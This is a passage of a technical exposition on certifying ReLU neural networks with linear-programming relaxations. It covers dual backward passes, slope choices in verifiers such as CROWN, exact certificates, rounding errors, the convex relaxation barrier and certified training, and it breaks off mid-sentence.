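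That maximum is infinite unless the coefficient of every activation and every preactivation is 0. Let $\hat\nu$ be the coefficient that an activation receives from the layers above it. In the last layer this is $\hat\nu^{[K]} = c$, and in the earlier layers it is $\hat\nu^{[k]} = W^{[k]\top}\nu^{[k+1]}$. The coefficients of x and ẑ then vanish if

$$(u-l)\lambda = \hat\nu + \mu + \tau, \qquad \nu = u\lambda - \tau.$$

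The second equation in Wong and Kolter's appendix should have τ instead of μ, since the inequality x ≥ 0 does not contain ẑ. This slip does not affect their result.

For a neuron that is always on, x = ẑ gives $\nu = \hat\nu$. For one that is always off, ν = 0. The terms that remain are the constants and the input, so the dual problem is to minimise

$$\max_{x \in X}\; \hat\nu^{[0]\top}x \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\nu^{[k]\top}b^{[k-1]} \;-\; \sum_{\text{unstable}} u\,l\,\lambda .$$

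### The backward pass

Once ν is known for one layer, the weight matrix gives $\hat\nu$ for the layer before it. The only remaining choice is how to split each $\hat\nu$ among the three sides of the triangle. A positive coefficient needs an upper bound on the activation, and the chord is the only side that provides one. Setting μ = τ = 0 gives $\lambda = \hat\nu/(u-l)$. A negative coefficient needs a lower bound, which the other two sides provide. Setting λ = 0 leaves the total $\mu + \tau = -\hat\nu$ to divide between them, and a number α between 0 and 1 is the share that goes to x ≥ ẑ. The result is a simple rule:

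$$\nu = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{always off} \\ \hat\nu & \text{always on} \\ \dfrac{u}{u-l}\,\hat\nu & \text{unstable, } \hat\nu \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,\hat\nu & \text{unstable, } \hat\nu < 0. \end{cases}$$

For a box of radius ε around $\bar x$, the maximum over the inputs also has a formula, because each coordinate moves by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The whole bound is then

$$\hat f^* \;\le\; \hat\nu^{[0]\top}\bar x + \varepsilon\,\|\hat\nu^{[0]}\|_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\nu^{[k]\top}b^{[k-1]} - \sum_{\text{unstable}} l\,\max(\nu, 0),$$

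where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Only this norm depends on the shape of the input set. For a Euclidean ball, the Euclidean length of $\hat\nu^{[0]}$ replaces it, and in general an $\ell_p$ ball calls for the $\ell_q$ norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. If X is some other polytope, one small linear program over the inputs alone does the job.

This is Theorem 1 of Wong and Kolter, restated for maximisation. They minimise $c^\top \hat z$ for a network without a final ReLU and call their lower bound J. Replacing their c with −c and their J with −J converts between the two conventions. Without a final ReLU, the recursion starts from $\nu^{[K]} = c$ instead of $\hat\nu^{[K]} = c$, but is otherwise the same.

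They call the recursion a dual network because it closely resembles backpropagation, which computes gradients for training. Backpropagation multiplies each coefficient by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. The dual network does the same for stable neurons and multiplies by a number between 0 and 1 for unstable ones. Every operation is differentiable, so a training procedure can also use the bound.

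In the example network, the pass starts with $\hat\nu = 1$ at the output, where l = −1 and u = 2. The chord slope is 2/3, so ν = 2/3, and each hidden activation receives the coefficient 2/3. The hidden chords have slope 1/2, so each hidden preactivation receives 1/3. The input coefficients are 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 for $x_1$ and 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 for $x_2$. With $\bar x = 0$ and ε = 1, the norm contributes 2/3 and the output bias contributes −2/3. The last sum contributes 2/3 for the output neuron and 2/3 for each hidden one. The total is 2, which equals the LP value.

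### The same pass as backward substitution

Other authors derived this computation without duality. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as backsubstitution, which encloses each activation between two straight lines, then rewrites the objective in terms of earlier and earlier layers until only the inputs remain.

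Two kinds of steps alternate. Replacing a preactivation with its formula $Wx + b$ is exact. Replacing an activation with a line can only raise the expression, provided that activations with positive coefficients get the upper line and those with negative coefficients get the lower line. At every stage, therefore, the expression is at least as large as the objective on every true run of the network. For the example network, this gives

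$$z \;\le\; \tfrac23(h_1 + h_2) \;\le\; \tfrac23\Big(\tfrac12(x_1+x_2) + 1 + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2) + 1\Big) \;=\; \tfrac23(x_1 + 2) \;\le\; 2.$$

The intermediate formula is also useful by itself because it bounds the output at each input, not just over the whole box. For example, the output is at most 4/3 when $x_1 = 0$.

The best upper line for a ReLU on [l, u] is the chord, because any other line that stays above the ReLU on this interval is at least as high as the chord at both ends, and so everywhere between them. No single α is best for the lower line x ≥ αẑ, because the line is exact for negative preactivations when α = 0 and for positive ones when α = 1.

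Every α in [0, 1] is sound. If ẑ is at least 0, then ReLU(ẑ) = ẑ ≥ αẑ. If ẑ is negative, then ReLU(ẑ) = 0 ≥ αẑ. Outside this range, the line cuts off true values. With α = 1.5, for example, a preactivation of 1 would need an activation of at least 1.5. A verifier can therefore choose α within this range using guesses, heuristics or an unreliable optimiser, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

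A lower bound on $h_1 + h_2$ shows how much the choice matters. With the same slope α at both neurons,

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\ge\; \alpha(x_1 + x_2) + \alpha(x_1 - x_2) \;=\; 2\alpha x_1 \;\ge\; -2\alpha.$$

The slope of the chord, α = 1/2, gives a lower bound of −1. The slope α = 0 gives 0, which is the true minimum, and α = 1 gives −2. Interval arithmetic also finds the true minimum, because both activations are at least 0. A backward pass with a poorly chosen slope can therefore give a looser bound than interval arithmetic, even though interval arithmetic takes the least compute, so some verifiers compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

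### How verifiers choose the slopes

Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l), the slope of the chord, so that the two lines are parallel. Fast-Lin, also from 2018, uses the same slope, as do DeepZ and Neurify. With this slope, the rule for ν no longer depends on the sign of the coefficient, so the pass becomes a chain of matrix multiplications. One chain gives both the upper and the lower bound for a neuron.

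They also argue that this is the largest α that adds no penalty at the neuron, but every α in [0, 1] has this property. When $\hat\nu$ is negative, the highest value of $\hat\nu x - \alpha\hat\nu\hat z$ over the three corners of the triangle is 0 for any α in that range. The choice only affects the coefficients that reach the earlier layers.

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) choose a slope for each neuron separately. As Salman and colleagues explain, the slope can depend on l and u so as to reduce the error between the lower line and the ReLU. If the error is the area between the two over [l, u], it equals

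$$\tfrac12(1-\alpha)\,u^2 + \tfrac12\,\alpha\, l^2 .$$

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at an endpoint, α = 1 if u > −l and α = 0 if u < −l. A neuron whose input range is mostly positive therefore gets the line x ≥ ẑ, and one whose range is mostly negative gets x ≥ 0. CROWN and DeepPoly produce the same bounds, as do Fast-Lin and DeepZ, although the methods in each pair have different starting points.

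Area is only a local measure. In the example network, both hidden neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so α = 0 and α = 1 give equal areas, but α = 0 gives the true lower bound of 0 while α = 1 gives −2. The best slope depends on how later layers use the neuron and can differ between objectives.

α-CROWN (2021) therefore treats the slopes as parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent to lower the final bound. It can stop at any time, since every intermediate set of slopes already gives a valid bound. A solver that works on the original maximisation problem has no such advantage. If it stops early at a feasible point, the value there may be below the LP value, and a number below the LP value might be below f* as well.

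| Method | Slope for negative coefficients | Lower bound on $h_1 + h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin | u/(u − l) | −1 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area | 0 or −2 (a tie) |
| α-CROWN | found by gradient descent | 0 with the best slopes |

Optimisation takes much longer than a single pass. Kern and colleagues ran α-CROWN on 100 digit images with two networks of six layers and 500 neurons per layer. For the network with sigmoid activations, it certified 27 images with its initial lines, in a total of 16 seconds, and 33 after optimisation, in 3,185 seconds. For the network with hyperbolic tangents, the count rose from 10 to 20 in a similar time. Neither network uses ReLUs, and for these curved functions the upper line is adjustable too, so the numbers are only a rough guide to the gain on ReLU networks.

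### Bounds for every neuron

The pass can also compute the preactivation bounds that the triangles need. An upper bound for one neuron comes from using its preactivation as the objective and running the pass from its layer back to the input. A lower bound comes from maximising the negative of the preactivation in the same way. The layers must be processed in order, as with the two linear programs per neuron, but the pass needs no solver.

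Every layer needs its own passes through all the earlier layers, so the total time grows with the square of the depth, whereas the time for interval arithmetic grows linearly. In Wong and Kolter's algorithm, the main computations are one pass for each input coordinate and one for each unstable neuron. They acknowledge that this part of their method scales worst.

The extra work gives tighter bounds because the pass accounts for how neurons depend on the same inputs. Wong and Kolter give an example with random weights, two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.05. The true range of one output is [1.81, 1.85], and the range over their convex relaxation is close to it. Bounding each layer separately gives [−11.68, 13.47].

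### When the best slopes reach the LP value

The backward pass uses either the chord or the two lower sides at each neuron, never both. Wong and Kolter justify this in their proof by incorrectly claiming that the chord and a lower side cannot both hold with equality. The chord meets x ≥ 0 at the corner (l, 0) and x ≥ ẑ at the corner (u, u). An optimal solution of the linear program can be at either corner, and the best multipliers may then be nonzero for both the chord and the lower side it meets there.

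Using both sides of a corner amounts to using ẑ ≥ l or ẑ ≤ u, which every triangle implies. If the relaxed earlier layers already keep ẑ within [l, u], these inequalities are redundant. One can then replace each use of them with a combination of constraints from the earlier layers, working back from the last layer to the input, so the bound with the best slopes equals the LP value.

Bounds from interval arithmetic, from backward passes and from linear programs all satisfy this condition, because each of these methods bounds ẑ over the relaxed layers. Exact bounds can violate it. For the output neuron of the example network, the exact bounds are [−1, 1], and the linear program with these bounds has the value 1. The backward pass gives

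$$z \;\le\; \tfrac12(h_1 + h_2) \;\le\; \tfrac12(x_1 + 2) \;\le\; 1.5,$$

and no slope can improve it, because no coefficient in the pass is negative. The full dual reaches 1 by adding the chord, 2z ≤ ẑ + 1, to ẑ ≤ z. So the tight bounds that Anderson and colleagues assume in their theory can make the linear program strictly better than any backward pass. The same can happen when a search fixes the state of a neuron, and β-CROWN adds multipliers for such neurons.

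Even when the best slopes give a bound equal to the LP value, gradient descent may not find them. The bound contains products of slopes from different layers, so it may not be convex in the slopes.

Salman and colleagues prove strong duality for a wider class of relaxations, including those with curved boundaries. The textbook proof assumes Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies the inequalities strictly. A neuron with zero weights, a bias of −1 and the loose bounds [−1, 1] violates this condition, because its preactivation is always −1 and the triangle has no height there. Salman and colleagues instead use the fact that the optimal value changes only gradually when the constraints shift slightly. Strong duality for linear programs requires neither Slater's condition nor this continuity argument.

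They also show that the dual of the exact problem, with the ReLU equations left in place, gives no tighter bound than the relaxation. Once the multipliers are fixed, each neuron contributes the maximum of a linear function over the ReLU graph between l and u. A linear function has the same maximum over the graph as over its convex hull, the triangle, so replacing the graph with the triangle does not change the dual bound.

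### Optimising the earlier bounds as well

All of this holds for fixed l and u. An optimiser can also adjust the slopes in the passes that produce l and u, and the resulting bound can then be lower than the value of a linear program that keeps the old l and u. Suppose the example network outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ along with z, and the objective is $z - h_1 - h_2$. Its true maximum is 0, reached wherever both hidden neurons are off.

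| Slopes | Lower bound l for z's preactivation | Bound on $z - h_1 - h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 in both passes | −2 | 1 |
| 1/2 for l, best slope in the final pass | −2 | 0.5 |
| Best slope in both passes | −1 | 0 |

With l = −2 and u = 2, the chord for z is $z \le \tfrac12(h_1 + h_2) + \tfrac12$, so the relaxation allows z = 0.5 when both hidden activations are 0. The linear program with these bounds has value 0.5, and no final pass can give a tighter bound. Changing the slope in the earlier pass from 1/2 to 0 raises l to −1. The chord then becomes $z \le \tfrac23(h_1 + h_2)$, and the bound falls to the true maximum.

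If linear programs also compute every earlier bound, the final LP value is at most the bound from optimised slopes. The LP intervals are at least as tight as those from any backward pass over the same layers, and tighter intervals give smaller triangles, so the result follows by induction through the layers. Computing the intervals this way takes two linear programs per neuron, while the optimised passes need no solver.

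### A certificate that anyone can check

The multipliers prove the bound, so a second program can check them without trusting the first. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, a preprint from December 2025, develops this idea with exact fractions. To prove that $Av \le g$ implies $q^\top v \le t$, the verifier supplies a vector y of fractions, and the checker tests whether

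$$y \ge 0, \qquad y^\top A = q^\top, \qquad y^\top g \le t.$$

If all three conditions hold, the implication is true, even if the solver that produced y contains errors. If any condition fails, the checker rejects the certificate, so a solver error can at worst leave the user without a proof.

With a safe limit of 2.5, the four multipliers from the first table pass these tests. They also yield a proof by contradiction, known as a Farkas certificate. When the unsafe condition z ≥ 2.5 is added to the program as −z ≤ −2.5, with multiplier 1, every variable cancels and the weighted sum becomes the impossible inequality 0 ≤ −0.5. Therefore, no point of the relaxation is unsafe. Gokavarapu uses such certificates when a search discards a branch. For a program with d variables, a Farkas certificate needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. The example has five variables and uses five multipliers.

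A checker can do exact arithmetic on the stored weights because every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. The fractions can grow long from layer to layer, since each chord slope u/(u − l) introduces a new denominator. Rounding every u up and every l down to a short number keeps the fractions manageable, and is safe because looser bounds are still valid.

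The checker has to build the inequalities itself from the network and the input set. If it accepts the triangles from the verifier, it also accepts the verifier's bounds l and u. Exact arithmetic would not catch a wrong bound, so each preactivation bound needs its own proof. For a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, a full certificate contains 400 proofs for the neuron bounds, two for each neuron, and nine for the rival classes. If the bounds come from backward passes, the certificate only has to store the slopes, and the checker can repeat the passes in exact arithmetic.

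Gokavarapu lists theorems, checking procedures and worked examples as contributions. These make a good case that the proofs are easy to verify, but they provide no evidence of how long exact checking takes for a large network.

### Solver tolerances

Linear programming solvers usually use floating-point arithmetic and tolerate small constraint violations, often around $10^{-6}$, so the value they report may be slightly below the true LP value. If the reported value is within the safe limit only because of this error, the certificate may be false.

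The dual offers a repair. Suppose the solver returns multipliers that nearly balance. First replace any negative ones with 0, then compute what is left over, $r = q - A^\top y$, exactly or with rounding in the safe direction. Every feasible v satisfies

$$q^\top v = y^\top A v + r^\top v \;\le\; y^\top g + \sum_j |r_j|\,B_j,$$

where $B_j$ is any known limit on the size of variable j. Such limits always exist here, because the inputs lie in X and every neuron has preactivation bounds.

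For example, suppose the solver rounds the three multipliers of 2/3 to 0.666. The raw sum $y^\top g$ is then 1.998, which is below the LP value of 2, so it is not a valid bound for the relaxation. The multipliers leave about 0.00067 of each hidden activation unaccounted for. Since neither activation exceeds 2, the correction is at most 0.0027. Adding it gives a valid bound of 2.0007, which is less than 0.001 above the LP value.

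A simpler option is to keep only the slopes α from the solver, clip them to [0, 1], and run the backward pass with them. The pass makes the multipliers balance by construction, so the solver's tolerance no longer matters. The only remaining errors are rounding errors in the pass itself.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

A backward pass adds up many thousands of products, and in ordinary floating-point arithmetic each operation may round the wrong way. A verifier can guard against this by rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down at every step. Salman and colleagues note that DeepPoly and DeepZ handle rounding this way, while other methods with the same formulas may not. A user therefore cannot tell from the formulas alone whether an implementation is sound.

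In the 2026 experiments by Kern and colleagues, α-CROWN produced NaN, the floating-point code for an undefined result, on both networks with a log-log activation function, and they counted this as a failure of the tool. But a program that reports a problem only when "bound > limit" is true would accept an undefined bound as a pass, because any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false.

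Exact arithmetic in the verifier removes these errors, but the deployed network also rounds, so its outputs can still differ from those of the real-valued function. In 2025, Szász and colleagues designed networks that exploit this difference, and even a perfect dual certificate would not have helped against them.

Closing the gap requires a bound on the rounding error of the network itself. In single precision, the computed sum of n products differs from the exact sum by at most about $n \cdot 2^{-24}$ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For a neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights of magnitude 0.1, this limit is about 0.004. The error can grow in later layers, but interval arithmetic can bound it. If the safe limit has already been subtracted from the objective, and rounding changes the result by at most δ, then f̂* + δ ≤ 0 certifies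 the program that actually runs.

The error bound δ may be too small to change the verdict for an ordinary classifier with a large margin. But for a sum such as $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, δ is about 6, while the exact answer is 1. A verifier that included δ would not certify a network that uses such a sum to conceal its behaviour.

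## How far the relaxed value lies from the true one

The relaxation error, f̂* − f*, is zero for some networks and large for others. Solving the linear program doesn't give the error, but one can sometimes prove that it is zero and can always bound it by running the real network once.

### When the error is zero

If every neuron is stable, the linear program contains only exact equations, so f̂* = f*. Every neuron is stable around any input at which no preactivation is exactly 0, provided the box is small enough. At the input (0.5, −1), the example network has hidden preactivations −0.5 and 1.5 and output preactivation 0.5. Changing each input by at most ε moves each of these by at most 2ε. If ε ≤ 0.25, no neuron can switch on or off, so the LP value is the true maximum, 0.5 + 2ε.

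The error can also be zero when many neurons are unstable. Suppose that c ≤ 0 and all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, while the first-layer weights and all biases may have any sign. Lowering an activation then never worsens the objective, so only the lower sides of the triangles affect the optimal value.

To prove that f̂* = f*, take any feasible point of the linear program, with activations $\tilde x^{[k]}$, and run the real network on its input to get activations $x^{[k]}$. The relaxed activations are never smaller than the real ones. In the first layer, both have the same preactivations, and every triangle requires $\tilde x \ge \max(0, \hat z)$, which is the real activation. If $\tilde x^{[k]} \ge x^{[k]}$ in some layer, the nonnegative weights give

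$$W^{[k]}\tilde x^{[k]} + b^{[k]} \;\ge\; W^{[k]}x^{[k]} + b^{[k]},$$

so the relaxed preactivations of the next layer are at least as large as the real ones. The lower sides of the triangles then force the relaxed activations to be at least as large too. Stable neurons preserve the inequality because their equations are exact. In the last layer, c ≤ 0 reverses it:

$$c^\top \tilde x^{[K]} \;\le\; c^\top x^{[K]} \;\le\; f^*.$$

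No feasible point therefore exceeds f*, even if the preactivation bounds are loose.

The example network meets the condition on the weights, so linear programming gives exact lower bounds on its output. For instance, let $x_1$ range over [0.8, 1] and $x_2$ over [−1, 1]. Both hidden neurons are unstable, but the lower sides of the triangles give

$$z \;\ge\; h_1 + h_2 - 1 \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) - 1 \;=\; 2x_1 - 1 \;\ge\; 0.6,$$

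and the real output at (0.8, 0) is 0.6. The relaxation is loose only when the objective is to maximise this network's output.

The condition c ≤ 0 never holds when c compares two output scores, because $c = e_i - e_{\text{true}}$ has an entry equal to 1. A bound for classifiers must therefore allow coefficients of both signs.

### A bound for one hidden layer

Consider a network with a single ReLU layer, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, and the objective $c^\top z$. Let $\tilde x$ and $\tilde z$ be the input and activations that the linear program returns. The real network's output at the same input is $z' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W\tilde x + b)$. Since $\tilde x$ is in X, $c^\top z'$ is at most f*, and so

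$$\hat f^* - f^* \;\le\; c^\top \tilde z - c^\top z' \;=\; \sum_i c_i\,(\tilde z_i - z'_i).$$

Each difference $\tilde z_i - z'_i$ is how far the relaxed activation lies above the ReLU graph. It is never negative, so neurons with $c_i \le 0$ add nothing to the sum. For an unstable neuron with $c_i > 0$, the difference is at most the height of its triangle. Stable neurons have no error. The result is

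$$\hat f^* - f^* \;\le\; -\sum_{\text{unstable } i} \mathrm{ReLU}(c_i)\,\frac{u_i\, l_i}{u_i - l_i}.$$

The proof compares the relaxed and real outputs at the linear program's input, so the two problems don't need to have the same optimal input.

Anderson and colleagues instead compare the relaxed output at the linear program's optimal input with the real output at the exact problem's optimal input. These inputs may be far apart, so they need an upper limit d on the distance between them. With $m_i = \min\{d\,\|w_i\|_*,\, u_i\}$, where $w_i$ is row i of W and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures the distance, their bound is

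$$\sum_i \left( \mathrm{ReLU}(c_i)\,\frac{u_i}{u_i - l_i}\,(m_i - l_i) \;+\; \mathrm{ReLU}(-c_i)\,m_i \right).$$

This bound is never smaller than the simpler one, and the two are equal when d = 0. The journal version, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2025), sets d to the diameter of X.

For the hidden layer of the example network with objective $h_1 + h_2$, the LP value is 3 and the true maximum is 2, so the error is 1. Both triangles have height 1, so the simple bound is 2. If $d$ is the square's diameter in the largest-coordinate norm, then $d = 2$ and the longer formula gives 4.

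The simple bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose two identical neurons, $h_1 = h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ with $t$ in $[-1, 1]$, feed the objective $h_1 - h_2$. The true value is always 0. The linear program allows $t = 0$, $h_1 = 0.5$ and $h_2 = 0$, because each neuron has its own triangle and no constraint requires the two activations to be equal. The LP value is 0.5, the height of the first neuron's triangle.

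### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, an error in one layer changes the preactivations of the next. Let $e^{[k]}$ be a vector of upper limits on how far the relaxed activations of layer k can differ from the real ones for the same input, and let $t^{[k]}$ hold the triangle heights, with 0 for stable neurons. Since the ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers,

$$e^{[0]} = 0, \qquad e^{[k]} = t^{[k]} + |W^{[k-1]}|\,e^{[k-1]}, \qquad \hat f^* - f^* \;\le\; |c|^\top e^{[K]},$$

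where the bars mean absolute values, entry by entry.

This bound is valid at any depth but can be very loose. In the example network, both hidden errors are at most 1 and the output triangle has height 2/3, so the bound is 2/3 + 2 ≈ 2.67, while the true error is 1. If the absolute weights feeding each neuron add up to 10, the recursion may multiply the bound by 10 at every layer. The bound also ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights, because it uses their absolute values. Anderson and colleagues prove their own bounds only for networks with one hidden layer.

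### Bracketing the exact value

For a particular network and input set, it is usually better to measure than to use a general formula. Running the real network on the linear program's input $\tilde x$ gives

$$c^\top z(\tilde x) \;\le\; f^* \;\le\; \hat f^*.$$

The true value f* lies between the network's real output at the solver's input and the LP value, so the relaxation error is at most the difference between the two, whatever the network's depth. In the example network, the solver's input (1, 0) gives a real output of 1 and the LP value is 2, so the error is at most 1.

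An attack can raise the lower end by starting from $\tilde x$ and searching for a worse input. In the example it would find none, because 1 is already the true maximum. Only a tighter certificate could narrow the gap there, by lowering the upper end.

For a whole test set, the corresponding quantity is the robust error, the share of images whose box contains an input that the network misclassifies. Attacks give a lower bound on this error, and certificates an upper bound.

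### How tight the best linear program is in practice

By 2019 there were many fast methods for bounding ReLU networks, each a way of solving the triangle relaxation approximately. Salman and colleagues asked how much a perfect solution would improve on them. They compared three designs:

- LP-ALL solves two linear programs for every neuron before the last layer to find its bounds, then one program for each rival class.
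- LP-LAST takes the neuron bounds from Wong and Kolter's backward pass and solves only the final programs exactly.
- LP-GREEDY uses the backward pass for everything and needs no solver.

LP-ALL required so much computation that the experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, which bounded the neurons of each layer in parallel.

The first experiment measured robust error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Most networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Salman and colleagues trained some normally, some on adversarial examples found by PGD, and some with Wong and Kolter's linear programming bounds. For comparison, they ran the exact integer programming solver of Tjeng and colleagues with a time limit of one hour. When the solver reached the limit, it gave a range instead of a single value.

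| Training | ε | Ordinary error | PGD (at least) | Integer programming | LP-ALL (at most) | LP-GREEDY (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
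| LP bounds | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| LP bounds | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, replacing the greedy pass with the best linear program raises the share of certified images from 28.66 to 38.41 per cent. But the exact solver proved that at least 65.63 per cent of the images are robust. So the relaxation fails to certify at least 27 per cent of the test images that are in fact robust, and possibly as many as 45 per cent, since the solver left some images undecided.

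For the network trained with linear programming bounds, LP-ALL gives an upper bound of 17.24 per cent on the robust error at ε = 0.1, less than 3 points above the exact value of 14.45 per cent. This network is also more robust than the PGD-trained one, whose robust error is at least 16.25 per cent, but it makes slightly more mistakes on unaltered images, 4.09 per cent compared with 3.33 per cent.

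At larger ε, the gap almost disappears, but the network is no longer useful. At ε = 0.3, it misclassifies 39 per cent of unaltered digits. The row for the normally trained network at ε = 0.05 is weak evidence about the relaxation, because the exact solver left more than 40 points undecided.

Salman and colleagues also tested a PGD-trained network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. At ε = 0.1, the exact solver bounded its robust error between 14.36 and 30.81 per cent, while LP-ALL gave an upper bound of 60.14 per cent and LP-GREEDY one of 67.50 per cent. LP-ALL's bound is therefore at least 29 points above the true robust error. This gap comes entirely from relaxing each neuron separately, because interval arithmetic already gives exact neuron bounds in the first layer.

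### The smallest harmful change

In the second experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest ε at which an image has no adversarial example. A binary search with PGD gives an upper bound on this radius, and a binary search with each linear programming method gives a lower bound. Because LP-ALL was slow, they used only ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

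On MNIST, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks trained normally or with PGD, and at most 1.5 times for networks trained with linear programming bounds. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for every kind of training. Solving the linear programs exactly didn't close the gap in any of these cases. Networks with random weights gave similar results.

Twenty images are a small sample. PGD may also fail to find the closest adversarial example, so part of each gap could be due to the attack. The first experiment suggests that this part is small, because PGD came within about 1 to 2.6 percentage points of the exact robust error where that was known.

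### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues call the limit they measured a convex relaxation barrier. They prove that it applies to every method that replaces each layer's ReLUs separately with a convex region, whether the method solves the primal problem or the dual. A faster solver or better slopes can move such a method closer to the LP-ALL value but not past it.

The theorem proves that a limit exists, and the experiments measure how restrictive it is for particular networks. There is strong evidence that it is very restrictive for small digit classifiers trained without regard to the relaxation, because the exact solver certified many images that LP-ALL could not. The evidence for colour photographs is weaker because it comes from ten images, with no exact results for comparison.

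The barrier does not apply to exact solvers, semidefinite relaxations, bounds on how fast the output can change, or probabilistic certificates. It also requires the neuron bounds to come from the same kind of relaxation, because exact bounds can reduce the error further, as they do in the example network.

Salman and colleagues identify three sources of looseness. The relaxation describes the inputs to each layer as a box, computes each layer's bounds from the loose bounds of earlier layers, and loses some accuracy at every unstable neuron. Joint constraints on several neurons address the first source. The splits that exact verifiers make reduce the other two, because neurons can have narrower ranges in each subproblem and fewer of them may be unstable.

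They also point out that the barrier need not prevent anyone from building a certified classifier. If the goal is to build a robust network rather than certify an existing one, training can search for weights that make the relaxation tight.

### Training against the relaxation

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on each training image. Robust training should reduce the highest loss anywhere in the box around the image, but finding that loss exactly is as hard as certification, so Wong and Kolter reduce an upper bound on it instead.

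For the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, the bound is easy to build. The loss depends only on the differences between the rival scores and the true score, and it rises with each difference. If $B_i$ is an upper bound on $z_i - z_{\text{true}}$ over the box, then every input in the box satisfies

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne \text{true}} e^{\,z_i - z_{\text{true}}}\Big) \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne \text{true}} e^{\,B_i}\Big).$$

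For example, with three classes and bounds of −2 and −1, the loss is at most 0.41 everywhere in the box. Each $B_i$ from the backward pass is differentiable, so training can lower the right-hand side by gradient descent.

Lowering the bound can make the network more robust, make the relaxation tighter, or both. Making neurons stable can tighten the relaxation, but it may also make the network less expressive. In the example network, subtracting β from both hidden preactivations changes the true maximum of $h_1 + h_2$ to 2 − β and the LP value to 1.5(2 − β), so the relaxation error shrinks from 1 to 0 as β grows from 0 to 2. At β = 2 the relaxation is exact, but both neurons are always off, so the network has the same output for every input. Training therefore has to balance tightness against accuracy, which helps to explain the high ordinary errors at large ε.

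Wong and Kolter used this method to train the digit classifier with a provable error below 5.8 per cent at ε = 0.1. They compare it with a semidefinite programming method that Raghunathan and colleagues developed at the same time, which guaranteed an error of at most 35 per cent on the same digits. Much of the difference probably comes from the networks, since the semidefinite method applied only to fully connected networks with two layers, while linear programming bounds also work for deeper convolutional networks. When Wong and Kolter trained a two-layer fully connected network, they got a lower robust error than the semidefinite method but a higher ordinary error.

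### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Salman and colleagues point to 2018 work by Gowal and colleagues, who trained networks with interval arithmetic and reached the best certified accuracy of the time, although interval bounds are often much looser than those of the triangle relaxation. This is surprising because tighter bounds would be expected to train better networks, since they penalise fewer harmless inputs.

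A bound that is loose for an arbitrary network can be tight for a network trained to optimize it. Training follows the bound's gradient, so both the bound's value and how it changes with the weights matter during training. After training, only its value for the final weights matters.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) attributes the advantage of intervals to two properties other than tightness, continuity and sensitivity. A bound is continuous if it does not jump when the weights change slightly. Its sensitivity is roughly how irregularly it responds to changes in the weights.

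The example network shows how a jump can occur. Add a small number β to both hidden preactivations and use the slopes of CROWN, which are 0 if u < −l and 1 if u > −l. When β is just below 0, both slopes are 0 and the lower bound on $h_1 + h_2$ is 0. When β is just above 0, both slopes are 1 and the bound is

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\ge\; 2x_1 + 2\beta \;\ge\; -2 + 2\beta.$$

A tiny change in the biases therefore moves the bound from 0 to about −2, while the true minimum stays at 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect the jump, so a training step that looks harmless may make the bound much worse. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 0 on both sides.

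Jumps cannot explain the disadvantage of Wong and Kolter's relaxation, because its slope, u/(u − l), approaches 1 as l approaches 0 and 0 as u approaches 0, so it does not jump when a neuron becomes stable. The disadvantage must come from something else, such as sensitivity or computing cost. Interval arithmetic is much faster, which leaves time to train larger networks for longer.

A network trained with bounds that are quick to compute can be verified afterwards with a tighter or exact method. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) combined interval bounds with adversarial examples during training, then verified the networks with branch-and-bound. They certified about 98 per cent of the test images on MNIST at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10 they certified about 63 per cent at ε = 2/255 and about 35 per cent at ε = 8/255. The network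 for ε = 8/255 classified only slightly more than half of the unaltered images correctly.

Certified accuracy is therefore high for simple digits and still low for small photographs under moderate changes. Newer verifiers can certify more images for a fixed network, as Chiu and colleagues did for Euclidean balls in 2026, but they cannot certify images on which the network is vulnerable.

### Which functions allow an exact relaxation

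Different ReLU networks can compute the same function but have different relaxation errors. If every function had a network with no relaxation error, training could in principle remove the error without losing accuracy.

For one fixed input set, such a network always exists. Suppose that a network's output g ranges from m to M on X. Adding two ReLUs gives

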